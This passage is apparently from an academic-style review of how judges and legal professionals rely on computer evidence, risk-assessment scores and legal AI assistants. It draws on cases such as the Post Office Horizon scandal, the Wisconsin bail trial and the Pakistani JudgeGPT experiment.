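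The presumption is also not solely to blame for the convictions. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems, and no rule of evidence works well if a prosecutor does that. The older, stricter rule in section 69 was not much of a safeguard either. In 1993 the House of Lords held in *R v Shephard* that someone familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being an expert. In a February 2026 debate, republished on the Parallel Parliament website, Lord Beamish described a postmistress who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, while section 69 was in force, so the rule failed to protect her if the case relied on computer records.

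Reform has been slow. In May 2022 a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption, since defendants could rebut it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). In January 2025 a new government called for evidence on changing it. The Ministry of Justice suggested that a reform should cover accounting programs, fraud detectors and AI. It suggested excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings because it feared disrupting the many routine prosecutions that use them.

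In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew that amendment and proposed a more flexible one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have guided judges on how much weight to give it.

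Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the March debate that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament. He also cited a letter from her about countries with stricter rules, such as Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output. Criminal justice there, he observed, had not ground to a halt. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, which left the presumption in force. The bill has since become the UK's Victims and Courts Act 2026. In September 2026 the ministry had still not added a response to its call for evidence, and the government that issued the call had left office.

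### Two courts and one risk assessment

Two courts reviewed the same model under the same law in *Downs v. Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* and disagreed, so procedure alone does not explain these results. Georgina Downs, who lived beside fields that farmers sprayed with pesticides, challenged how the British government assessed the danger to people like her. The government estimated the exposure of a bystander who was near a field during spraying. Downs argued that this did not adequately cover residents, who may breathe in several chemicals every season for years.

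She disputed an assumption about who is exposed and for how long, and official advisers were also divided over it. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had criticised the assessment in 2005, while the government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides defended it. In 2008 the High Court ruled for Downs. The judge found solid evidence that residents had suffered harm and held that the government's approach did not comply with European law.

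The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2009. It held that he had substituted his own evaluation of the evidence for the government's, when he should have intervened only if the government had made a manifest error. The appeal judges ruled on who should evaluate the evidence, so they did not need to decide whether the model protected residents well enough. Someone who knew only the two results would think one court had rejected the model and the other had trusted it.

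Wagner and colleagues call *Downs* a "flip-flop" and conclude that judges have developed no clear approach to models. They also mention *Australian Pork*, an Australian case in which a higher court reversed a lower one over a risk assessment. Two reversals are not much evidence, because appeal courts overrule trial judges on every kind of subject. But *Downs* does show how much the outcome depends on a judge's view of her role. Both courts had to rule the policy lawful or unlawful, and they reached opposite answers largely because they disagreed about how closely to examine it.

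### Where the law allows a middle course

Many legal decisions have more than two possible results. A sentencing judge who gives a risk score some weight, as *State v. Loomis* allows, can add three months to a sentence instead of six. At a bail hearing, she may be able to choose between release on a signature, a small payment and a large one. If yes-or-no rulings caused the split between trust and rejection, the split should be smaller in these settings. If judges there still either followed scores completely or ignored them, procedure would be a poor explanation.

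Admitting evidence is also less final than excluding it. Jurors never hear about a model that the judge excludes, but they can give an admitted model as little weight as they like. The threshold for admission can therefore explain why a court discards a moderately useful model, but not why anyone believes an admitted one completely.

Courts reviewing regulations can also do something between accepting and rejecting a model. They can send it back to the agency for better reasons or more data, as they did in the Lake Erie and sewage sludge cases. The agency can keep the model if the extra work supports it.

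In many civil cases, the parties privately negotiate a result between total victory and total defeat. If both sides think there is a 40% chance the court will accept the family's groundwater model, a claim worth £1 million is worth about £400,000 before trial, and they may well settle near that figure. The settlement then gives the model roughly the weight it should have given its uncertainty, without any ruling. The disputes that reach judgment are often those in which the two sides disagreed most about their chances, so published decisions probably make the legal system look more all-or-nothing than it is.

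When a judge must choose between two outcomes, only the order at the end of the opinion has to be all-or-nothing. In the reasons, the judge can say that a model is reliable for some purposes and weak for others. In the Black Hills logging case, Judge Battey had to uphold the timber sales or block them, but that choice did not prevent him from asking how accurate the HABCAP model was.

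## Do judges follow risk scores in real courts?

Bail and sentencing courts make thousands of similar decisions, some with a model's output and some without. Researchers can compare the two groups, which they could not do with a single lawsuit over logging or formaldehyde. A judge setting bail also has no agency to defer to, so if a score changes her decisions, she has either given it some weight or used it to protect herself from blame.

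### The Wisconsin trial

The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court. In 2017 the county decided to introduce the Public Safety Assessment and test it at the same time. Soon after an arrest, the defendant appears before a judicial officer called a commissioner. The commissioner can release him on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail.

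In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the commissioner got a printout only if the number was even. The printout gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, a flag for violent crime, and a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. Prosecutors could not predict the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the defence lawyer described the defendant's job and family.

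Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Because staff calculated a recommendation even when the commissioner did not see it, the researchers could measure agreement in both groups. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
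|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Commissioner gave a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time, but in the trial's table that is the rate for judges who did not see it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Commissioners still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases in which they saw it.

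The last row of the table shows why Imai and colleagues had reported little overall effect on decisions. Commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 defendants in each group, but the tool changed who received them. It moved some defendants towards cash bail and a similar number towards release.

These figures don't support the suspicion that judges follow risk scores to protect themselves from blame. A commissioner with that motive should give way mainly when the tool recommends cash bail. But the printout removed about one in seven of the disagreements where the tool recommended cash bail, and nearly a quarter of those where it recommended a signature bond. The numbers are too small to show that commissioners preferred the lenient advice.

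PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing where the defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". When a case is this close, the tool can decide the outcome even if the commissioner gives it little weight.

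The trial did not isolate the effect of the score. The printout also listed the criminal history and age used to calculate it, and lawyers on both sides received the printout, so they may have argued differently. Commissioners saw the tool in half of their cases and could have applied what they learned from it to the rest, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and his co-authors tried to limit this problem by using only each defendant's first case.

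*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial, which assigned cases until the end of 2019. The shift towards the tool's recommendations was again modest but statistically significant. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when she did not.

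### Why the decisions changed and the results did not

A commissioner makes a mistake if she gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or if she requires cash from someone who would have behaved without it. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the trial, that researchers can count only the first kind of mistake, because their data come from the decision system they hope to improve.

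Random assignment offers a way around this problem, because the groups with and without the printout should contain about the same share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of defendants in the group without the printout received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. If 70% of each group would commit no new crime on a signature bond, then commissioners required cash unnecessarily from 17.6% of defendants without the printout and 16.9% with it. If the share is 75%, both figures rise by five points, but the difference is still 0.7 points. The researchers can therefore estimate how the printout changed the rate of unnecessary cash bail without knowing the rate itself.

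Signature bonds for people who did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Together, the two changes amount to a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the error rate. A simple calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of around seven points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect, a moderate improvement or a moderate deterioration. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, found no statistically significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crime or violent crime. The full trial had similar results. Griffin and colleagues report that 28% of defendants in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and that there was no significant difference in days spent in jail or in measures of racial fairness.

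Griffin and colleagues consider two explanations for this result more likely than commissioners ignoring the tool. The first is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. (Those figures cover only defendants who spent some time out of jail, so commissioners may have kept the riskiest high scorers out of the comparison by jailing them.) The second is that the type of bond rarely affected how defendants behaved. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on one type of bond and behave on another. If the tool changed six decisions in every hundred, and bail affected 5% of the people concerned, it altered the conduct of about three defendants in every thousand, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

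Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have been harsher than the commissioners and would have needlessly required cash from more people, especially non-white defendants. Whether that makes it worse depends on how bad a needless demand for cash is compared with a missed court date or a violent offence. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the commissioners if a needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, which is rare, it favoured them even if a needless demand is only about a third as bad as a violent offence. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the evidence did not clearly favour the tool at any of them.

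On these results, commissioners would have lost little by ignoring the printout. The researchers calculated that commissioners should follow its predictions of new crime only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, and that even this policy would barely reduce errors. Commissioners shifted slightly towards a tool that predicted worse than they did, so if anything they trusted it slightly too much. They could hardly have known this, since the trial was the first good test of the tool in their county.

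### Virginia's fading score

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined its effects in a 2024 observational study, which had no random comparison group like the Wisconsin trial's. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations and its influence shrank over time.

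That decline matters because people who worry about automation bias usually expect reliance on a tool to grow as it becomes routine. The study does not establish why reliance fell. Judges may have found the score unhelpful, or they may have paid less attention to it once the policy was no longer new.

Age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended. Pruss (2023) adds in *Ghosting the Machine* that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the score. Risk tools rate young defendants as higher risk because young people reoffend more, but many judges think youth makes a defendant less blameworthy. A judge who discounts the score for a 20-year-old but follows it for a 40-year-old is in effect rejecting the assumption that youth should count against a defendant, whether or not she knows how many points the tool gives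 for age.

Race also predicted departures from the scores. Black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias against an out-group. Pruss cites a similar finding from Kentucky, where judges ignored a bail tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. Following a model in some cases and not in others is therefore not always a sign of careful thought.

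Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to avoid prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people partly because of warning signs that the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than they estimated.

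### Which judges gain by overriding

Whether a judge should depart from a score depends on what she knows that the score leaves out. The best attempt to measure this is a 2025 study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. Some of those judges did better than the tool and others did worse.

For example, suppose a judge releases 80 of her 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. If she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, only 12 would have done so. Her overrides therefore led to four more failures without reducing the number of people jailed. A colleague who also releases 80 but has only ten failures is judging risk better than the score does. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers used the random assignment of cases to estimate how the people each judge jailed would have behaved if released.

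To find the source of the difference, they collected case-report details that the tool did not use, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer, and trained a model to predict the decisions of each group of judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the extra details improved the model's predictions for the successful judges but worsened them for the unsuccessful ones. The successful judges apparently responded to these details consistently, while the others may have reacted to them in one case and not in the next.

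If a court administrator told every judge to follow the tool more closely, judges whose overrides do harm would make better decisions, but judges whose overrides improve on the tool would make worse ones.

### The pooled studies

In a 2019 review, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools. The pooled odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, so if courts without a tool jailed 40% of defendants, courts with one would jail about 30%. The pooled odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

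Jailing a quarter fewer people would be a large change, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. But Viljoen and her colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak overall. Many studies compare a court before and after it adopts a tool. Courts often adopt one because they already want to jail fewer people, and they may change other practices in the same year. The Wisconsin trial avoided this problem and found no effect on time spent in jail.

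Even if a court really jailed fewer people after adopting a risk tool, we would learn little from that about how its judges use the scores. They might have followed the low scores, or the tool's introduction might have made them more lenient with everybody.

### "Useless" in Pennsylvania

The clearest case of judges ignoring a tool comes from Pennsylvania, which introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Only two of the judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it changed what they did. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

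The way the tool presents its results helps to explain this. It adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and the current offence to reach a total between 0 and 18, but judges never see the total. They see a small box on the sentencing form. If the defendant's risk is low or high, the box contains "Additional Information", which suggests ordering a report on his background before sentencing. If his risk is in between, it contains "NA". A judge who sees "Additional Information" cannot tell from the box whether the tool rates the defendant as low or high risk.

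This odd design came from a long public dispute. Between 2017 and 2019, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 pieces of testimony, nearly all of them hostile, and many warned that the tool would reinforce racial bias. A 2010 law required the commission to produce a tool, so it could not drop the project, but it removed the most controversial features, including the display of the score. The critics' moral objections thus led to a tool that was less dangerous but also gave judges little information.

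Each judge also kept to a settled practice on background reports, whether that was to order one after every trial or hardly ever. In the two largest counties, the reports mostly repeated what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant, and ordering one could take 60 days or more. One judge would not accept a computer program as a reason to leave a defendant in jail for another eight weeks.

Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe the county had such a tool, called a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss.

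Some of the judges objected to risk scores in general. About half worried that a formula would miss a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this applied to them. But these complaints usually came up later in the interviews, often from people who also said they wanted more data. A small majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case. Four were outspoken advocates of other tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this one.

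Pruss therefore blames organisations more than distrust of algorithms, citing the counties' different practices on reports, the changes the commission made under pressure, and the poor flow of information to judges. Her interviews support this well. They also fit badly with the view that judges have no interest in how a model works. More than half of the judges she interviewed wanted different information from the tool, such as how it reached its assessment ("Show me the math") or how different sentences affect reoffending. The request about sentences matches Starr's complaint that risk tools predict the wrong thing.

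These results warrant caution because only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she states that she has supported campaigns against this kind of technology. However, the judges who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, and even they ignored the tool. The sentencing commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. A more serious limitation is that judges who never saw a score cannot show how judges respond to one.

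### Is there any sign of over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk tools, and that the tools have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. They add that good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in American courts, and that researchers need to follow judges for longer.

The first part of that conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. Frequent overrides show that judges do not follow a tool automatically, but a judge who overrides it in a quarter of her cases could still trust it too much in the rest. The tools in these studies were also mostly simple points systems with weak predictions. A more accurate model might justifiably change judges' decisions more, or it might make judges complacent. Nobody has run a trial like Wisconsin's with such a model.

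The studies show that judges do not generally accept whatever number the computer produces, at least with these tools and in these places. Judges may rely more heavily on people than on scores. In a 1975 study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges said they weighed many factors, but they seemed to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Mandeep Dhami later found that a simple rule using very few factors described bail decisions well in two British courts. If judges commonly simplify in this way, a risk score has to compete with shortcuts they already use.

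### Extremes or selective use?

These results don't show whether individual judges always follow the tool or always ignore it. In Wisconsin, the printout cut the rate at which commissioners disagreed with the tool from 30.1% to 24.5%, a drop of about 19%. Every commissioner might have given way in about a fifth of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed. But the drop would have been the same if commissioners who always followed the tool had made 19% of the decisions and commissioners who never looked at it had made the rest.

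The full trial suggests that commissioners gave the tool partial weight. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, the printout reduced signature bonds by 13 percentage points. It raised low cash bail ($500 or less) by 11 points and higher amounts by only two, so most of the shift was to the middle option. This evidence is weak because the tool may have recommended low bail for many of these people.

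In Virginia, according to research that Pruss cites, judges differed widely in their attitudes to the score and in whether and how they followed it. Age, employment and race affected departures from the score, so at least some judges followed it for certain defendants and not for others, though some may well have always followed it and others never. The differences among the 62 bail judges would also be hard to explain if each judge either always followed the tool or always ignored it. Judges came closest to wholesale rejection in Pennsylvania, where they ignored a text box.

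Researchers could also use the Wisconsin data to compare how often each commissioner agreed with the tool with and without seeing its printout, which was shown only when the case number ended in an even digit. A commissioner who always followed the tool would agree with it in every even-numbered case, while one who ignored it would agree equally often in even-numbered and odd-numbered cases. Because the data cover only a handful of commissioners, the results would be weaker evidence about judges in general than about Dane County.

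## Do lawyers and judges follow model advice in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can measure how far lawyers shift their answers towards the advice they receive. They can also give two groups the same number, telling one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person. This comparison matters because people tend to cling to their own opinions whoever advises them.

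### One forecast, three sources

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% paralegals and 29% police or other law enforcement, with some overlap. Only 2.8%, or about 29 people, had been judges.

In the first experiment, respondents read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each person's age, sex, charge and criminal record. They estimated the chance that each defendant would commit another felony within two years, then saw a second forecast and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second forecast to a survey of 286 people like the respondent, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past cases.

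Kennedy and two co-authors had earlier run a similar experiment on a national sample, so the results show whether legal professionals differ from everyone else. Weight here means the share of the distance to the advice that a person moved:

| | Law and law enforcement | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the advice less than half weight | 79% | 72% |
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | 12% | 7% |
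| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |

The algorithm's lead over the judge is small. On a second measure, final forecasts were about one percentage point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This measure is less precise because it also reflects where people started, but the formula for weight ignores the direction of a change. Someone who moved from 40% to 30% after seeing advice of 70% would count as having moved a third of the way towards it. The safest conclusion is therefore that these respondents relied on an algorithm at least as much as on an experienced judge, which is strong evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. The survey had much less influence than the algorithm or the judge on both measures.

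The descriptions may have made respondents more likely to favor the algorithm. They read that it drew on thousands of defendants' records, while the judge had only her experience. Preferring the forecast based on more data could be sensible and need not reflect awe of computers.

A preference for the algorithm also doesn't mean that respondents trusted it too much. In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, online workers who saw the same kind of facts predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. When a respondent's forecasts are about as accurate as the advice, she will usually do best to average the two. Most respondents gave advice less than half the weight, whatever its source, so they probably adjusted their forecasts too little, provided that the advice was about as good as COMPAS.

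Kennedy and colleagues detected no difference in how lawyers, paralegals and police responded to the three sources. They left judges out of that comparison because there were too few.

### What people said and what they did

After the experiment, respondents explained why they had or hadn't trusted the advice. One wrote of the algorithm, "I have no idea what it's calculating", but had given it 4.5% more weight than other sources of advice. Another thought algorithms were unreliable on human behaviour, but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. A third wrote that "Algorithms are good" but had given the advice no weight.

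The researchers picked these examples from a large sample and do not report how closely stated trust and actual reliance were correlated. The gap between the two also seems narrower than the examples suggest. Comments about the algorithm were on average slightly more positive than those about the judge or the survey. Participants disapproved most clearly at the end, when the researchers asked them all about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing. A lawyer can oppose that trend and still think that the forecast in front of her contains some information. Someone who says she never completely trusts algorithms can also move her estimate a third of the way towards an algorithm's without contradicting herself.

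Opinion surveys are a poor guide to what judges will do with a score. In *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, Fine, Le and Miller looked for signs of algorithm aversion and appreciation in 381 judges' answers to a question about whether AI could remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions. Such answers show what judges think of the idea, but a judge who dislikes it may still use a score when she has one.

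Some comments that Kennedy and colleagues collected bear on whether legal professionals think about a model's assumptions. One respondent wanted to know what database the algorithm used and how its designers had created it. These are the right questions, but the survey did not include the answers, so respondents had to decide how much weight to give a forecast they could not examine.

### Warrants and sentences

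In the second experiment, the same people were asked to imagine that they were a judge deciding whether to let investigators search a robbery suspect's home. The evidence was an identification made with 75% confidence by an anonymous informant who had seen footage of the crime on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a facial recognition program that had analysed the footage.

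Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with the program than with the informant. According to the article's introduction, respondents also relied on the program more than on the eyewitness, but the results show almost no difference between the two. One respondent wrote that "facial recognition don't lie", a clear example of the answer-machine view. Another worried that the data could be racially biased but said they would probably still issue the warrant.

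In the third experiment, the algorithm no longer had the most influence. A defendant with no criminal history had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The state's guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but respondents were advised that he was low risk and should get two years. They chose sentences closer to this recommendation when it came from a probation officer or the prosecutors than when it came from an experienced judge or an algorithm.

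One possible reason is that people accept a machine's forecasts but not its judgments about punishment. Kennedy and colleagues also suggest that respondents were more sceptical because courts do not yet use algorithms to recommend sentence lengths. Neither explains why respondents discounted the judge's advice about as much as the algorithm's. They also propose that people take a prosecutor's plea for leniency seriously because it goes against what prosecutors usually want, which is plausible and does not depend on attitudes to computers.

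The survey ran in October and November 2022, ending a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents' opinions of algorithms may have changed a good deal since then.

### A risk score for two children

Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, tested 251 people with experience of child welfare or juvenile law. Most were practising lawyers, but ten were judges and 13 were law students. The participants read about Jonas, aged ten, and Carlos, aged five, whom the state might remove from home because of possible neglect. Trail based both stories on real Texas cases in which the parties had disagreed about removal.

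Participants answered as if they were the judge. On a six-point scale, they rated how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. Trail then showed them a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and asked the same questions again.

Compared with a low score, a high score raised support for state custody by about 0.6 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. It lowered support for leaving them with their mothers by about 0.9 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. Medium scores had a quarter to half as much effect, and their effect on support for Jonas's foster placement was too small to distinguish from chance. A participant's first answer was still the best predictor of the second.

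Trail is concerned that even medium scores pushed lawyers towards removing a child. But everyone in his experiment received a score, and he compared medium scores with low ones. He would have found the same difference if low scores had reassured participants and medium scores had had no effect.

Whether participants changed their judgments too much depends on how accurate they believed the score was, and Trail told them that the model was 90% accurate. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a child is in danger, and the score is right 90% of the time, both for children who are in danger and for children who are not. She should raise her estimate to 90% after a high score and lower it to 10% after a low one. In the experiment, participants' answers after high and low scores differed by less than one point on a scale whose ends were five points apart. Danger is only one consideration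 in such a case, so a lawyer need not change her decision as much as her estimate. Even so, the participants seem cautious given the accuracy they were told.

No real child welfare model that Trail discusses is 90% accurate. He modelled his imaginary tool on Allegheny County's, which has an AUC of only 0.7 to 0.8, according to the county. A careful lawyer would also ask what the imaginary tool predicts with 90% accuracy. The Allegheny tool partly predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which is not the same as whether the child is in danger. Trail's survey used rating scales, so it could not show whether any respondents thought of this.

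No one received the same warning from a social worker, so the experiment cannot show whether participants gave the score more weight because it came from a model. The repeated questions began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which may have suggested to participants that they should change their answers. Their confidence in their answers hardly changed (on Jonas's custody, the average rose from 3.5 to 3.6 out of 5). It would probably have risen more if they had thought the score settled the question.

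### When the same score helps one defendant and harms another

Two experiments tested only judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges to sentence a man convicted of a drug offence to probation, jail or prison. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The man was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either did or did not include the results of a risk assessment. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the experiment, gives the probability that judges would send him to jail or prison:

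| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The risk assessment made jail or prison about 15 percentage points more likely for the poor man and 15 points less likely for the affluent one. If the four groups were of equal size, these effects canceled out, and the overall rate was about 53% with or without the assessment. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that judges had ignored it. In the Wisconsin bail trial, too, the tool had an effect but the total did not change.

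The researchers think that judges who didn't see the assessment treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, while judges who saw it were thinking about the future and took poverty as a sign that the man was more likely to offend again. His assessed risk was the same in both versions of the case, so judges who simply accepted the result should have treated the two men more alike. This makes it hard to sort judges into those who follow models and those who reject them, because the influence of the risk information depended on whether the man was poor.

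With about 85 judges in each group, chance could move any of the four percentages by about ten points either way, so the reversal is more certain than its exact size. The researchers deliberately wrote a case that could reasonably end in either probation or prison. They warn that the effect may be weaker in a real courtroom, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, found less influence. In their experiment, 139 judges from the United States and Canada read about an adolescent boy guilty of a minor theft. The file described few or many risk factors, with or without a formal risk rating. The rating had no significant effect on where judges wanted to place the boy, or on how blameworthy and treatable they thought he was. However, it led them to recommend more intensive programmes for the high-risk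 boy and made their recommendations more consistent.

This design separates the effect of the rating from the effect of the facts behind it. A judge who already knows about the boy's many risk factors may learn little from the word "high". However, only 28 judges saw the high-risk boy with a rating and 45 saw him without one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on placement. Only about 7% of the invited judges gave usable answers.

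The 139 also exclude 31 judges who failed questions checking whether they had read the case properly. Excluding them is normal practice in an experiment, but judges who overlook a score in a real file still decide the case. In Pennsylvania, judges often overlooked the tool.

### Seeing the advice first

Experiments on lay people help explain how advice influences people, though they cannot show what a judge would do. Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo found that risk scores anchored people's own estimates. Ujué Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before forming their own judgment. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that machine advice about defendants changed decisions only slightly on average.

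Judges are also susceptible to anchoring. Trail cites experiments by Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues in which irrelevant numbers influenced the damages judges awarded and the sentences they imposed. Kennedy and Trail both asked people for their own answers before showing them any advice, so their results may understate how much a score would sway a judge who found it in the file. In the other two experiments, the judges found the risk information in the file.

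A court could limit anchoring by withholding the score until the judge has written a provisional decision. Allegheny County does something like this with its hotline staff, who see the score only after making an initial decision on whether to investigate.

### Did everyone move a little?

None of these studies of legal professionals reports how individual responses were distributed, so we can't tell whether participants split into those who fully followed the advice and those who ignored it. Kennedy and colleagues come closest, but they divide responses only into those that gave the advice more than half weight and those that gave it less. The 79% below half could have ignored the advice completely or all moved a third of the way toward it.

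The professionals' written comments show that at least one of them adopted the algorithm's forecasts entirely and at least one ignored them, but not how common either response was. The comparison with the national sample is more useful. The algorithm had the same 6% advantage over the judge in both samples, and its effect might well have differed between them if legal training made people unusually likely to accept or reject a model. The professionals could still have been more sharply split than the averages show, but nothing in the published results suggests this.

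In the two experiments on judges alone, researchers compared judges who saw the risk information with judges who did not, so they cannot tell how much it changed any individual's judgment. Trail's data are more promising, because each participant answered the same questions about two children before and after seeing a score. His article reports average effects, but he has made the data available, so anyone could count how many participants never changed an answer and how many changed it for only one child. Full adoption of the score would still be hard to recognise, because participants answered on rating scales and a risk score does not correspond to a particular answer about custody.

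### Advice from language models

Language models can advise on an entire legal decision. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested one such system on 66 law students. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Before issuing one, the court is supposed to check that the case meets certain legal requirements. The system assesses each requirement and gives a recommendation, citing supporting documents for the reviewer to check.

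Assistance helped most with requirements that involved a long search through documents, where it reduced errors by up to 62% and the time needed by up to 34%. These figures don't show how critically the students used the advice. If the system is right 95% of the time, a student who copies every recommendation will make mistakes in only 5% of her answers and finish quickly. To distinguish her from a student who checks the citations, researchers would need to see what each does when the system is wrong.

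In the largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

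Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. They were also more likely to ask it to improve or summarise text, and less likely to ask open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. The judges used the assistant more for some tasks than others, and a short course could change which ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal professionals accept or reject a model as a whole.

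Districts with more judges who had received both the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed did not cause many obvious mistakes, although some people may not appeal a bad ruling because they lack money or advice. The experiment measured the effect of having the assistant and being trained to use it, but not how often judges followed its answers or whether they noticed when one was wrong.

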